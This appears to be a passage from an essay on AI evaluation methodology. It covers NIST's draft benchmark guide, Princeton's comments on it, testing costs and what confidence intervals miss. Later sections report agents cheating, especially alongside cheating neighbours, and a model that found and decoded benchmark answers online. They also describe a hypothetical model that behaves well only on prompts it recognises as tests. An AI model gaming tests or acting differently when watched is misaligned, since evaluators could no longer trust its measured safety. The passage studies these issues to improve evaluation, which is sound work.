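### What NIST and its commenters ask for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests, and accepted comments until March 31. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the practices are voluntary and cover choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft calls for evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. It separates variation between sampled answers from variation between test items, and warns that the statistical analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format or the agent's environment. It also suggests publishing results for individual items alongside averages, and lists the release of transcripts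 as an emerging practice.

The Princeton researchers want several of these provisions to be stronger. They think a single run should not support a claim that a model is reliably capable, and they would make repeated runs a basic requirement. Evaluators would report how much each task's outcome varies between runs. The researchers also want evaluators to test with reworded prompts and changed environments, and to report the worst outcomes and how severe the failures are.

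Following all of this advice would have answered most of the questions about the cyber range and the cheating scores. Readers still would not know how many comparisons an evaluator had tried, which settings the evaluator had rejected or why the sampling had stopped. The Princeton recommendations don't mention these facts, but readers need them to judge whether an interval is as reliable as it appears.

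Some details have to stay private, because publishing test items lets developers train on them. In separate guidance on cheating, NIST suggests releasing data for a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest as a held-out test. An evaluator who can't share transcripts can still describe the configurations and explain how people or models checked the transcripts for cheating.

### The cost before a release

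Evaluators can reply that they lack the money and time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that fast development and rising computing costs are putting pressure on the people who test new models. AISI's *Optimal stopping* notes that evaluations are becoming longer and more expensive while release cycles leave less time to run them.

The objection is sound for only some remedies. Stating the number of runs, the stopping rule and the settings tried takes a few sentences, and Holm's correction takes seconds to compute. Wider coverage does cost money, though computing is not always the largest expense. Thesis9 reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run on the cyber range used about $50 of computing. To support a claim about hardened networks in general, AISI would have to build many more networks.

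Smaller tests can free some of the budget. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* describes research that cut the computation for a large set of tests by a factor of 100 to 200 and left the ranking of models almost unchanged. Another project reduced MMLU from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. That may be enough to rank models by general ability, but 100 prompts without a failure leave an upper bound of 3% on the failure rate. When a release date rules out a larger test, the evaluator can make a narrower claim.

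### What no interval covers

An interval describes how much a result might vary if the evaluator repeated the same test. It does not cover other ways people may use the model. In Vaid's experiments with networks of agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. A precise estimate of the cheating rate for agents working alone could therefore be far too low for the same agents in a team.

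Evaluators can correct for some differences between test requests and real use. If they know the failure rate for each kind of request and each kind's share of real use, they can weight the failure rates by those shares.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found and decoded the answers online. In this case, the model used its knowledge of the test to cheat, not to appear safer.

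Suppose a model recognises 90% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well on them, but fails on 5% of the others. Its measured failure rate will be 0.5%, with a 95% interval of about 0.4% to 0.6% for 10,000 independent prompts. In ordinary use, where nothing looks like a test, the model fails 5% of the time. A larger sample of the same kind of prompts would only narrow the interval around 0.5%. Evaluators would need prompts that the model can't distinguish from real use, or evidence from real use, to detect the gap.
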